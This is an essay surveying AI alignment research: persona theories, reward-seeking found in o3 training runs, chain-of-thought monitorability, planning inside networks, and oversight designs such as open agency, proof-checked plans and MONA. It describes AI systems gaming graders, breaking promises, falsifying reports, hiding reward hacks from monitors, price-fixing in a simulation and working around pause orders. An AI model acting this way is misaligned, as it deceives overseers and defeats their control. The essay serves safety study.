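In 2022 a writer using the name janus published *Simulators*, an essay on models trained only to predict text. It compares the network to the laws of physics in a simulated world, and the characters in the text it generates to things that happen in that world. The same laws can produce a general or a pacifist, so it makes little sense to attribute either character's goals to the laws.

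Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a related view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In the game of twenty questions, one of their examples, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot says it has thought of one, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. On this view, the model keeps many possible characters open, and the conversation gradually narrows them down. Shanahan and his co-authors also warned that role play could do real damage, for example if a character that acts out a fear of being switched off can send emails or spend money.

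These accounts fit models that have only learned to predict text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, extend them to commercial assistants. In their account, a network first learns to portray many personas, because predicting a story about two rival colleagues, for example, requires some model of what each believes and wants. Further training then refines one persona, called the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, and its traits largely explain the product's behavior.

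Marks and colleagues use the theory to predict that when developers reward a reply to an input, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would give that reply. This would explain a strange result that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious, so on this account the training pushed the Assistant towards malicious characters in general. When researchers changed the requests to ask openly for insecure code, which a helpful character might also write, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect.

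Evidence also comes from networks' internal activity. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious in this way. They found a pattern of activity that largely controlled the change, and the same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Misbehaviour became more common when they strengthened the pattern and less common when they weakened it. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how much the model is behaving like an assistant. This direction exists before assistant training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

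A persona can also pick up goals from fiction. Researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with private reasoning that mentioned a "secret goal", and left the model to finish the sentence. The model filled in making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. It's hard to see how any part of its training could have rewarded paperclip production. More likely, the prompt called for an AI with a secret goal, and the network produced the version most common in its training text.

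The theory's weakness is that it can explain too much. When an assistant behaves like a person, this counts as evidence of a persona. When it makes mistakes no person would make, such as denying that 3 + 5 = 8 and then apologising, Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was portraying a coherent character badly. That may be true, but the theory is most useful where it predicts the result of training, as it does for models trained on insecure code.

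### Whether the network has aims of its own

If all of an assistant's goals belong to its persona, developers can concentrate on giving it a good persona. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all the goals do belong to the persona, and describe a range of possibilities.

On one extreme view, the network is like an alien creature wearing a mask, which people in the field call a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. It plays a friendly assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no preferences about what happens to it.

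Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose which character appears. If developers train a system to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters has that aim. Deception could arise in the same way. Suppose a network can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to portray a lying Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would still mislead the user, even though Bob is honest about what he knows.

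One character may also be acting as another, or the network may be following a story. In a story where power eventually corrupts an assistant, the assistant could be sincerely helpful for a long time first. It would have no plan to become corrupt, so even a perfect examination of its present character would not reveal the problem.

One experiment looked for Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences in text outside the Assistant's own words. The researchers gave the model a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means a probability puzzle about dice, which the model likes, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variations, it generally favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the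 same network before assistant training gave each outcome about an even chance.

The model was writing the user's words here, so its preferences affected more than the Assistant's replies. This counts against the idea that the network is still a neutral predictor after training, but it doesn't establish that there is a shoggoth. The Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. Also, when given ordinary text with no conversation in it, such models mostly continue it much as they did before assistant training.

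Goal-directed behaviour can arise without a persona. Networks that began with random settings and no human games to copy have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. Language models start with a large stock of characters, and it is easier for training to adapt one of these than to build something new. Marks and colleagues expect it to become less certain that training will adapt an existing character as developers do more later training, though they didn't find that their theory predicted behaviour any worse during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

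### Systems that only predict and explain

Bengio and colleagues made the case for doing without goals in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a Scientist AI, which would explain the world from observations and answer questions about it, but take no actions to change it. One part of the system generates theories that could account for the data. Another uses these theories to work out how likely an answer is. In outline, the calculation is

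P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

where the sum runs over the theories. Suppose the drug company asks whether the next trial will show liver damage. The system gives a probability of 0.3 to a theory that the molecule is toxic to the liver, on which damage has a probability of 0.8. It gives 0.7 to a theory that the earlier cases had another cause, on which damage has a probability of 0.1. The answer is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. A system that reported only its favourite theory would have answered 0.1, and the company might have gone ahead.

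The proposal is useful even if other developers keep building agents. A Scientist AI could estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and ordinary software could block the action if that chance exceeds a set limit.

Predictions affect the world when people act on them. A forecast that a supplier will fail can cause the failure by driving away its customers. A system that learned to choose answers for this effect would have something like a goal of making the world easier to predict. Training on a fixed set of past data gives it no practice at this, because its answers can't change the data. Developers could also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

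Questions about plans raise a harder problem. If the company asks which sequence of actions would most probably get the plant built, a good enough answer contains the plan, including ways around likely obstacles. The Scientist AI has still taken no action, but anyone could put it in a scaffold that carries out its answers. It would then be the planner inside an agent, and the company may well have commercial reasons to build such an agent.

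### Is solving long tasks the same as wanting?

This possibility is central to a dispute between Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. In 2023 many people had noticed that language models were poor at long tasks and didn't seem to want anything. Soares argued that these were more or less the same fact.

Soares uses "want" to describe behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. In his sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares thinks that long tasks require this persistence because the world is too surprising for a complete plan. A biologist, for example, can't write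 down in advance what to do after every possible experimental result. Someone has to look at each result, work out what it means and decide how to pursue the original aim from there.

He then claimed separately, and with less argument, that the target a capable system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on or the one its users asked for. He and Yudkowsky later made the same point with the example of sweeteners. If a system has learned to overcome obstacles in general and its target is wrong, people who try to switch it off are another obstacle.

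Christiano replied that a system can be good at working out which action would best achieve X without wanting X. We can ask the same system which action would best achieve Y, and it will answer just as well. This holds even when something unexpected happens, because we can ask again after each surprise. If a system pursues X only in the sense that it proposes good strategies for X when prompted, then "you can control what it wants by giving it a different prompt." The usual arguments about AI risk assume a system whose aims people can't change and can't easily test. Christiano thinks Soares moves from the harmless sense of wanting to the dangerous one without justifying the step.

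How we describe the drug project depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Suppose first that the system is the language model alone. A manager asks it how to finish the plant by June, and it proposes a second steel supplier. The manager then asks how to cancel the plant at the lowest cost, and it drafts letters ending the contracts it has just recommended. It does nothing between the two requests. Christiano describes this kind of model, which can plan around any obstacle to whatever aim it has been given.

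The model and its scaffold can also be treated as a single system. The scaffold puts "finish the plant by June" into every prompt, along with notes on what has happened so far. When the steel supplier goes bankrupt, the system finds another. When an inspector objects to the drains, it has them redesigned. An outside observer would see a system that keeps steering towards a finished plant, which is wanting in Soares's sense, even though the model itself would have helped to cancel the project just as readily.

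Both descriptions are correct, and the risk depends on how the scaffold handles a new instruction. If a manager's order to pause replaces the goal in the scaffold, the agent will next plan how to pause. If the scaffold merely adds the order to the notes, below an unchanged goal of finishing the plant in June, the model may treat the order as one more delay to work around. The agent might also have permission to edit its own scaffold, so a new prompt gives people control only if it replaces the stored goal and the agent can't change it back.

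Soares's argument therefore succeeds for many complete agents, and such an agent isn't harmless just because its language model has no fixed aims. But the argument doesn't show that people will be unable to redirect the agent. To show that, Soares needs his claim that training leaves targets in the network itself that a new prompt doesn't replace. Christiano doesn't rule this out, and thinks systems might well end up wanting reward.

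### What reinforcement learning adds

Much of the later training of language models is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (often a program that runs automatic tests) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward changes the network, but the network can change without representing the reward. The model might simply learn to write good code. It might also learn to work out what the grader scores highly and produce that.

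Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from the better-known problem of reward-hacking, in which a system earns a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend. A boat in a racing game that circles endlessly to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward. A model is reward-seeking if it considers cheating on a test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, even though it has done what its designers wanted.

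That makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since the grader usually rewards what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to pull the two apart. They took versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different stages of one reinforcement learning run aimed at improving its abilities, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards some behaviour, f, and a developer that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two. Their basic measure is

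gap = R(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, developer wants f)

where R is how often the copy does f. A positive gap means that the model sides with its grader.

They used this roundabout method because a capable model that reads a grader's preferences in its prompt may suspect a test. In some earlier trials, models did suspect one and sided with the user. The documents also had to describe a conflict between the grader and users, because a model that learns only that its grader likes a certain style of code may reasonably infer that users like it too.

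In one experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty | Documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished |
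|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a second task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues also used neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average tendency to side with the grader rose during training, although the increase was small or uncertain in some tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that later versions of the model had merely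 become better at absorbing documents.

To check the method, they trained another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a known party, and the measure identified that party in most cases. They also tested a version of this model whose training by Redwood Research had taught it to cheat on coding tests. On one matter of style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Its training had involved tampering with test files, but the documents never mentioned such tampering, so the model seems to have learned something broader than that one trick.

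These results are some of the best evidence that training can leave a goal in the network that a user's prompt doesn't replace. A reward-seeking model will usually follow a prompt, because graders usually reward that, but its obedience depends on what it believes about the grader. However, the results come from one run of one family of models on short tasks, and the o3 versions had not had the safety training that a product normally gets. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect didn't appear. The method is sensitive to how researchers write the documents, so the negative result could be due to either the documents or the model. The evidence so far doesn't show that every reinforcement learning run produces reward-seekers.

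Differences in the variety of training may help explain why some runs produce reward-seeking and others don't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, where enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

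In a simplified example, a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, with a starting weight of 1 in 100, and a general habit of working out what the grader will reward, with a starting weight of 1 in 1,000,000. Each round of successful practice doubles the weight of each habit used, and there are 20 rounds. If every round uses the same kind of task, both habits double 20 times and the specific habit stays 10,000 times stronger. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each specific habit doubles only twice, to 0.04. The general habit still doubles 20 times, to about 1.05, and ends up about 26 times stronger than each specific one. This is awkward for developers because varied training is also the obvious way to teach a model to do what people intend in new situations.

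The calculation assumes that the model shows the general habit at least occasionally. Training can't reinforce what a model never does, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* proposes that developers influence which motivations a model tries out. This connects reinforcement learning to personas, because a network that begins training as a conscientious character may find conscientious ways to score well, which training will then strengthen.

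A model might also learn targets of this sort other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible, and that their risks differ. For example, a model that cares only about its score on the current task has little reason to plan for next year, while one that cares about whether developers will keep and deploy it has more.

### Training a better character

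Developers can also try to instil good goals through training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of doing this in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits.

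This fits the persona theory quite well. Good advice requires reasons, and a character who gives good reasons for honesty is probably honest in other ways. A model that learns the right answer to one type of dilemma may have learned only how to answer that type.

OpenAI tried reinforcement learning for the same purpose. It wrote realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering, each designed to put pressure on a trait such as honesty or openness to correction, and rewarded the model for showing that trait. Compared with a model that received the same amount of other training, the trained model did better on more than 80 per cent of over 50 independent tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour.

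Jack Lindsey, one of the three who set out the persona selection model, nevertheless wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is puzzling, because a few thousand examples of bad code can corrupt a model's whole character. One possible explanation is that an assistant is already expected to be good, so another example of good behaviour gives the network little evidence about which character it is portraying, whereas sabotage is surprising and gives it much more. Reward-seeking could also contribute, since a model that tracks its grader may learn from character training only that this grader rewards kindness.

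Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem by training simpler agents on one or more tasks in sequence. They used more than 100 training sequences and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, where behaviour depended largely on which features had been most salient in training. A developer who wants to know what a system has learned should therefore ask which features were most salient in its training, as these may differ from what the developer meant to teach.

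### Questionnaires and working agents

Many tests of a model's values describe a situation and ask what the model would do. The answers are informative about a working agent only if they still hold when the model runs in a scaffold, and there are several reasons to doubt this. A questionnaire gives the model a tidy description in which the moral issue is obvious, whereas an agent on the drug project has to notice that one item among thousands of lines of invoices, emails and error messages points to a safety problem. The agent can also do anything its tools allow, including things the tester never thought of, rather than choose from two or three options. Finally, the results of its actions go into the next prompt, so a small early mistake can affect everything that follows.

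A model may also be unable to predict its own conduct. To answer "would you falsify the report?" accurately, it would have to predict what it would do after forty steps of work with a deadline approaching. People are not very good at this either. Zhou and Ackerman found that models don't work harder for the outcomes they say they prefer, which suggests that the gap between what models say and what they do can be wide even in a short writing task.

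Questionnaires still have some value because they take little effort to run and can show when a model's answers openly endorse something terrible. A persona that is stable in conversation may also be stable elsewhere. But a company that has tested only the model doesn't yet know how the agent will behave. It should test the agent too, and repeat the tests when it changes the tools, the memory or the standing instructions.

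### How supplied goals go wrong

The simplest failure occurs when a system follows a bad instruction. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business and maximise its profits. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The instruction is enough to explain this behaviour without a hidden drive, since some human businesses use the same methods to pursue profit. The company in the running example could get a similar result by telling an agent to enrol as many patients as possible. It would do better to specify who is eligible, how many patients the trial needs, what the agent may spend and when the task ends. Drexler's argument depends mostly on such limits, because a task is bounded only if someone sets them.

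Christiano's point also applies to misuse, since a system that will plan for any goal it's given will plan for a thief's. The thief may not need access to the prompt, because an agent reads emails and web pages as it works and may follow instructions hidden in them. Developers respond by training the Assistant to refuse some goals. They want a system that authorised people can redirect within limits, and those limits have to come from the character or from software around it.

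Characters can also drift. Lu and colleagues found that some conversations, including emotional ones, moved models away from their usual assistant persona and made untypical behaviour more common. A character has plenty of time to change during a long project, and an agent's notes may carry the change into each new prompt. Character training can make the starting point more stable, but finding out whether the character stays stable requires tests as long as the real work.

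Goals left over from training are the hardest to find, because the system may behave well whenever it believes someone is grading it. One useful test is to give the complete agent its real tools, change its goal halfway through a long task, and look for actions that still serve the old goal. Testers can also vary what the agent believes about who is checking its work. This could show managers that the agent on the drug project reports liver damage only when it expects an audit, which they could not learn from a list of its stated values.

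## Plans kept inside a model and plans written out for review

Managers who can't tell what goals an AI system has can still ask to see its plans before it acts. Drexler's open agency depends on this, because in it people choose among written plans. Reviewing plans protects the company only if the written plan includes everything important that will happen and the managers can tell a good plan from one that merely reads well.

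### From a brief to a revised plan

In the running example, the company has stopped the trial because some patients showed signs of liver damage. The plant is half built, and the managers have to decide what to do with it.

The managers start by writing down what they want and know in a brief. It might require that the plant can supply 40,000 patients a year within 18 months of a decision to resume, limit spending until then to £20 million, and rule out any cuts to safety equipment. The danger is that they leave something out. If they care about keeping the site's skilled workers but forget to say so, no later step will take those workers into account.

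Several models receive the brief, along with the drawings, contracts and trial data, and each writes one or more plans. One plan is to pause all construction. Another is to finish the building but order no more equipment, and a third is to refit the plant to make an older medicine. A single model can write many plans, but they may all be versions of one idea. Models trained on mostly the same text may also all miss the same option.

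Other models then act as critics. Given the plans and the brief, they list faults and compare the plans. One fault might be that a pause would let the building permit lapse in March. Critics can miss serious faults or bury them under trivial ones, and they could collude with the models that wrote the plans.

The managers read the shortlist and the criticisms, and either approve a plan or ask for a better one. Choosing a plan gives the models very little information about what the managers want. A choice among n plans conveys at most log₂ n bits, which is 3 bits for eight plans and only about 32 for four billion, while a single plan may be thousands of words long. The managers will usually do better to explain what is wrong with a promising plan and have a model rewrite it. Because they are busy, they may also approve whatever the summary recommends.

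An approved plan becomes a set of limited tasks. An agent might be told to delay the steel deliveries, with a budget of £200,000, a deadline and permission to email one supplier. It returns either a new delivery schedule or a report that it couldn't get one. This process can go wrong if someone forgets to set a limit, or if several tasks that are harmless alone add up to something nobody approved.

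Finally, monitors compare the agents' reports with other evidence, such as confirmation from the supplier, and pass the results to the managers. If the supplier will delay delivery only for a fee of £1 million, for example, the pause may no longer be the cheapest plan, so the managers add the fee to the brief and go back to the models. This step fails if the news arrives after the steel has been delivered, or if the only report comes from the agent whose work is in question. The managers may also continue with a bad plan because they have already spent so much on it, which good reporting will not prevent.

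People already use AI like this on a small scale, for example when a model suggests several itineraries and a traveller has it book one. Drexler argues that the same approach will work for much larger projects.

### Dividing roles without dividing competence

This procedure doesn't require weak models, because Drexler divides roles, not competence. The proposer's knowledge of chemistry might exceed that of everyone in the company combined, but it can't spend money or email the supplier, and its role doesn't include judging its own plan.

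Nate Soares objected to Drexler's earlier proposals for dividing AI into services. He expected that either the parts would be too limited to matter, or one of them would be generally intelligent and bring back the whole alignment problem. The division of roles addresses the first concern. The second remains partly valid, because a very capable proposer with bad goals would be writing the plans that all the other roles work from. Drexler has to reply that such a proposer would struggle to get a harmful plan past capable critics and careful managers.

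A company could also demand written plans and strict budgets from a unitary agent. This would bring some of the same benefits, but the agent would be reporting on itself and could depart from the plan while carrying it out. Separating the roles gives other systems and people a chance to notice such departures.

### Planning inside the network

A language model can also plan without writing the plan down. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known evidence, which is that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, plans ahead when it completes rhyming couplets. Because the model writes one word at a time, it could in principle wait until the end of a line to look for a rhyme.

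The researchers gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found activity inside the network that represented the words "rabbit" and "habit". Without intervention, the model ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model ended it with "a powerful habit". Altering this activity changed the ending only when they did so at the line break. The model had evidently picked its rhyme there and written towards it.

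*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) turned this result into a general definition. A model plans if it represents a word before producing it and that representation influences the words leading up to it. This is stricter than requiring only that researchers can detect the later word early on, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use.

Follow-up work suggests that a model may encode a coming rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested open models of more than ten sizes from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, a simple statistical test could predict the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break, and it worked better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced that activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

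*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested the two parts of the definition separately in Qwen-3 models. The researchers first found the activity associated with the rhyme at the end of the opening line. They reversed it by multiplying it by −3, and multiplied the activity for a different rhyme by 7. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, a fairly high rate given that they rhymed correctly only about 60 per cent of the time without interference. Next, the researchers gave an unaltered model the words that led up to the new rhyme, and it finished the line with the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. The intervention had changed the target rhyme, but the altered model hadn't written a line that suited it.

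A similar study, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, found full planning in a simpler case. Some models already represented "accountant" when they chose the article before it, and this led them to write "an" rather than "a". When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results. Using simpler methods on 23 open models, it found evidence of planning both in rhymes and in answers to questions. The studies probably disagree partly because they define a plan differently and partly because they tested different models. Most of the models tested are small by current standards, so the negative results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

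Choosing a rhyme several words ahead is much simpler than planning a factory. A model does limited computation before each word, so on a long problem it normally has to write down intermediate results and read them back. People have more to inspect when the model has to write more down.

### What written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Unlike the plan that the managers read, which is written for other people, the chain of thought is closer to the model's rough work. It may include an alternative that the model rejected, or a thought about how to avoid an inspection. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called access to this text a new and fragile opportunity for safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading the chain of thought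 can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at a model's actions and final outputs.

A written plan is not a complete record, though. When Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers, the models often wrote explanations that justified those answers. *What's the plan?* treats this as another sign of hidden planning, since a model can't argue towards an answer it hasn't already represented in some way. A model could likewise choose a supplier for a bad reason and then write a sensible comparison of prices and delivery times.

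OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less useful: how well the model solves problems without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can change what its reasoning shows when asked to, which is called controllability. Together they give some idea of whether a model could hide something, but they don't measure whether it does.

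Models that predict ordinary text better also tend to reason better without writing. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, calculated over N pieces of text, called tokens, that the model has to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, and every developer tries to reduce it. draganover (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that the progress that makes models more capable therefore also lets them do more of their work where reviewers can't see it.

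Changes to the network's design can have the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its activity through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing each word. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's written reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

The evidence on how well models can control their written reasoning has become less reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little of this control, and that further training and longer reasoning reduced it. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues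 at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties people rely on to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less useful for review by rewarding reasoning that looks good. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures that Google published with Gemini 4 Argon, from a small training run that was not part of any product. At the start of the run, 11.2 per cent of the model's reward hacks went unmentioned in its reasoning. After training with a grader that could see the reasoning, 36.4 per cent did, and signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions had also become more common. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the share of unmentioned hacks stayed about the same.

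Training a model with a little pressure on its written reasoning may do no visible harm. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training and saw no clear reduction in how well people could monitor them. It still tries to avoid the practice.

Training can also make a model's reasoning more useful for monitoring. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries a lot of information about its output. This stage doesn't involve a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. They tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful through other training, which in one case had taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. This is encouraging, but reasoning that predicts which supplier a model will choose may still leave out why.

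A suspicious passage in a model's reasoning is therefore worth the company investigating, but clean reasoning is rather weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The written plan also has to withstand review without support from the model's account of how it produced the plan.

### Does a plan have to be readable?

Drexler expects plans in an open agency to be readable because other systems have to carry them out. Those systems must be able to interpret a plan as a series of actions, so it can't consist of unexplained activity inside a network. He thinks people will usually be able to interpret it too, with some caveats. Managers can reject poorly explained plans.

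Writing plans out for review works well for instructions, because an agent can't order steel without knowing the grade and quantity. But people can follow every instruction in a plan without understanding what the plan will do. Suppose a plan for the next drug trial schedules blood tests four weeks after the last dose and gives the clinics' convenience as the reason. Nurses could carry it out without realizing that a patient's liver may have recovered enough by then for the test to look normal, which would make the drug appear safer than it is.

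The text would be the same whether the model had overlooked this effect or intended it. A critic that checks only whether the plan is clear will approve it. To find the problem, the critic has to work out what the tests would show if the drug were harmful, which takes medical knowledge and more effort than reading the plan. Looking at the model's reasons may help distinguish a mistake from an attempt to deceive, but the company needs to change the schedule either way.

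The argument from execution is also weaker when models carry out the plan. A subtle choice of words might convey something to another model that a human reader would miss. The plan would then be clear enough to execute without being fully legible to the managers.

Competition between plans adds a further problem, because managers choose the plan that looks best. Suppose that a plan's apparent quality, A, is the sum of its real quality, Q, and its persuasiveness, S. If Q and S are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then the expected real quality of a plan that scores A is

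E[Q | A] = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_S²) × A

where σ_Q and σ_S are the standard deviations of quality and persuasiveness. If both are 1 and there are ten plans, the one that looks best will on average be 1.09 above the mean in real quality and 1.09 above it in persuasiveness. A perfect judge would have found a plan with a quality of 1.54. If plans vary twice as much in persuasiveness as in quality, so that σ_S is 2, the winner will on average be only 0.69 better than the mean but 2.75 more persuasive.

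Choosing still helps in both cases, because the chosen plan is better than one picked at random. The problem gets worse if developers reward models whenever managers pick their plans, because training will then favour whatever gets a plan picked. Past a certain point, writing better arguments may be easier than finding better plans. Critics help if they check the facts behind a proposal, but they add to the problem if they too are swayed by good writing.

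### Proof in place of judgement

David Dalrymple (known as davidad) proposed the Open Agency Architecture, a design that relies much less on how convincing a plan looks. People and AI systems first write a formal model of the relevant part of the world, and people specify which outcomes are acceptable. A powerful AI system then searches for a plan and a proof that, according to the model, the plan satisfies the specification. Nothing acts on the plan until a separate program has checked the proof.

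Nobody has to trust the system that searches for a proof, because a correct checker will reject an invalid one however clever the system is. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking it is routine, as with a large sudoku.

The world model also has to represent what people don't know. Instead of a single probability for each event, it contains a set of probability distributions, M, and the plan has to be acceptable under all of them. In simplified form, the condition is

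for every P in M: P(specification holds | plan) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the largest risk that people will accept. Suppose that three models of a reactor put the chance of a toxic leak at 0.1, 0.3 and 2 per cent, and that the limit is 1 per cent. If the company considers the models equally likely, the average risk is 0.8 per cent and the design passes. Under Dalrymple's stricter rule it fails, because one of the models gives a risk above the limit.

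The proposal depends on several hypotheses. One is that people can build a world model that is accurate enough for the task and that they understand as well as they understand existing science. Another is that some features of the future are simple enough for people to understand, and that a plan would make a catastrophe very unlikely by keeping those features within bounds. Dalrymple thinks the hypotheses are all plausible, and that if any is false, people will find out before they deploy anything.

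That last claim seems optimistic. A world model can fit all the existing data and still lack the mechanism that matters, in which case the proof would be valid but the patients would still be harmed. Dalrymple once criticized related work on similar grounds, arguing that no formal model can prove what will happen in the real world, but he now thinks good enough models are possible.

Another difficulty is that a strong search tends to find plans that exploit gaps in the specification. If the specification limits leaks into the air but not into the river, the cheapest plan that passes may well use the river. People are also bad at judging long formal statements, and even a few hundred lines can be too many. Dalrymple answers that the specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. Like the law, it can rule out certain harms fairly clearly and leave most other matters open.

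The company could use this method more easily for the plant than for the drug, because engineers already have good mathematical models of pressure, heat and the strength of steel. Nobody has a comparable model of everything a new molecule might do to a liver.

By March 2024, Dalrymple considered his first draft largely outdated. He had replaced it with a thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. He no longer uses "Open Agency Architecture" as the name of a particular proposal, though he still regards Safeguarded AI as an example of an open agency architecture.

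### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

A company without a formal model of its project has to keep relying on judgement, but it can at least avoid training its systems to find plans that nobody can judge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to do this in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for everything that follows from a step, including the results of its own later steps:

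value of a step = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ and r₃ are rewards for later ones, and γ sets how much the later ones count. This lets training discover long strategies that people don't understand. MONA cuts off the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval of the present step:

value of a step = r₁ + approval

The overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, but the estimate can't depend on what actually happens afterwards.

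Suppose an agent writes the acceptance tests for a reactor and later designs the reactor to pass them. It scores 0.9 for writing thorough tests, but its design will then score only 0.5. If it writes easy tests instead, it scores 0.7 for the tests and 1 for the design. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training favours easy tests, which earn a total of 1.7 against 1.4 for thorough ones. MONA compares only the scores for the tests, 0.9 and 0.7, so the agent learns to write thorough ones. The agent might still be able to see that easy tests would help it later, but training doesn't reward it for acting on this.

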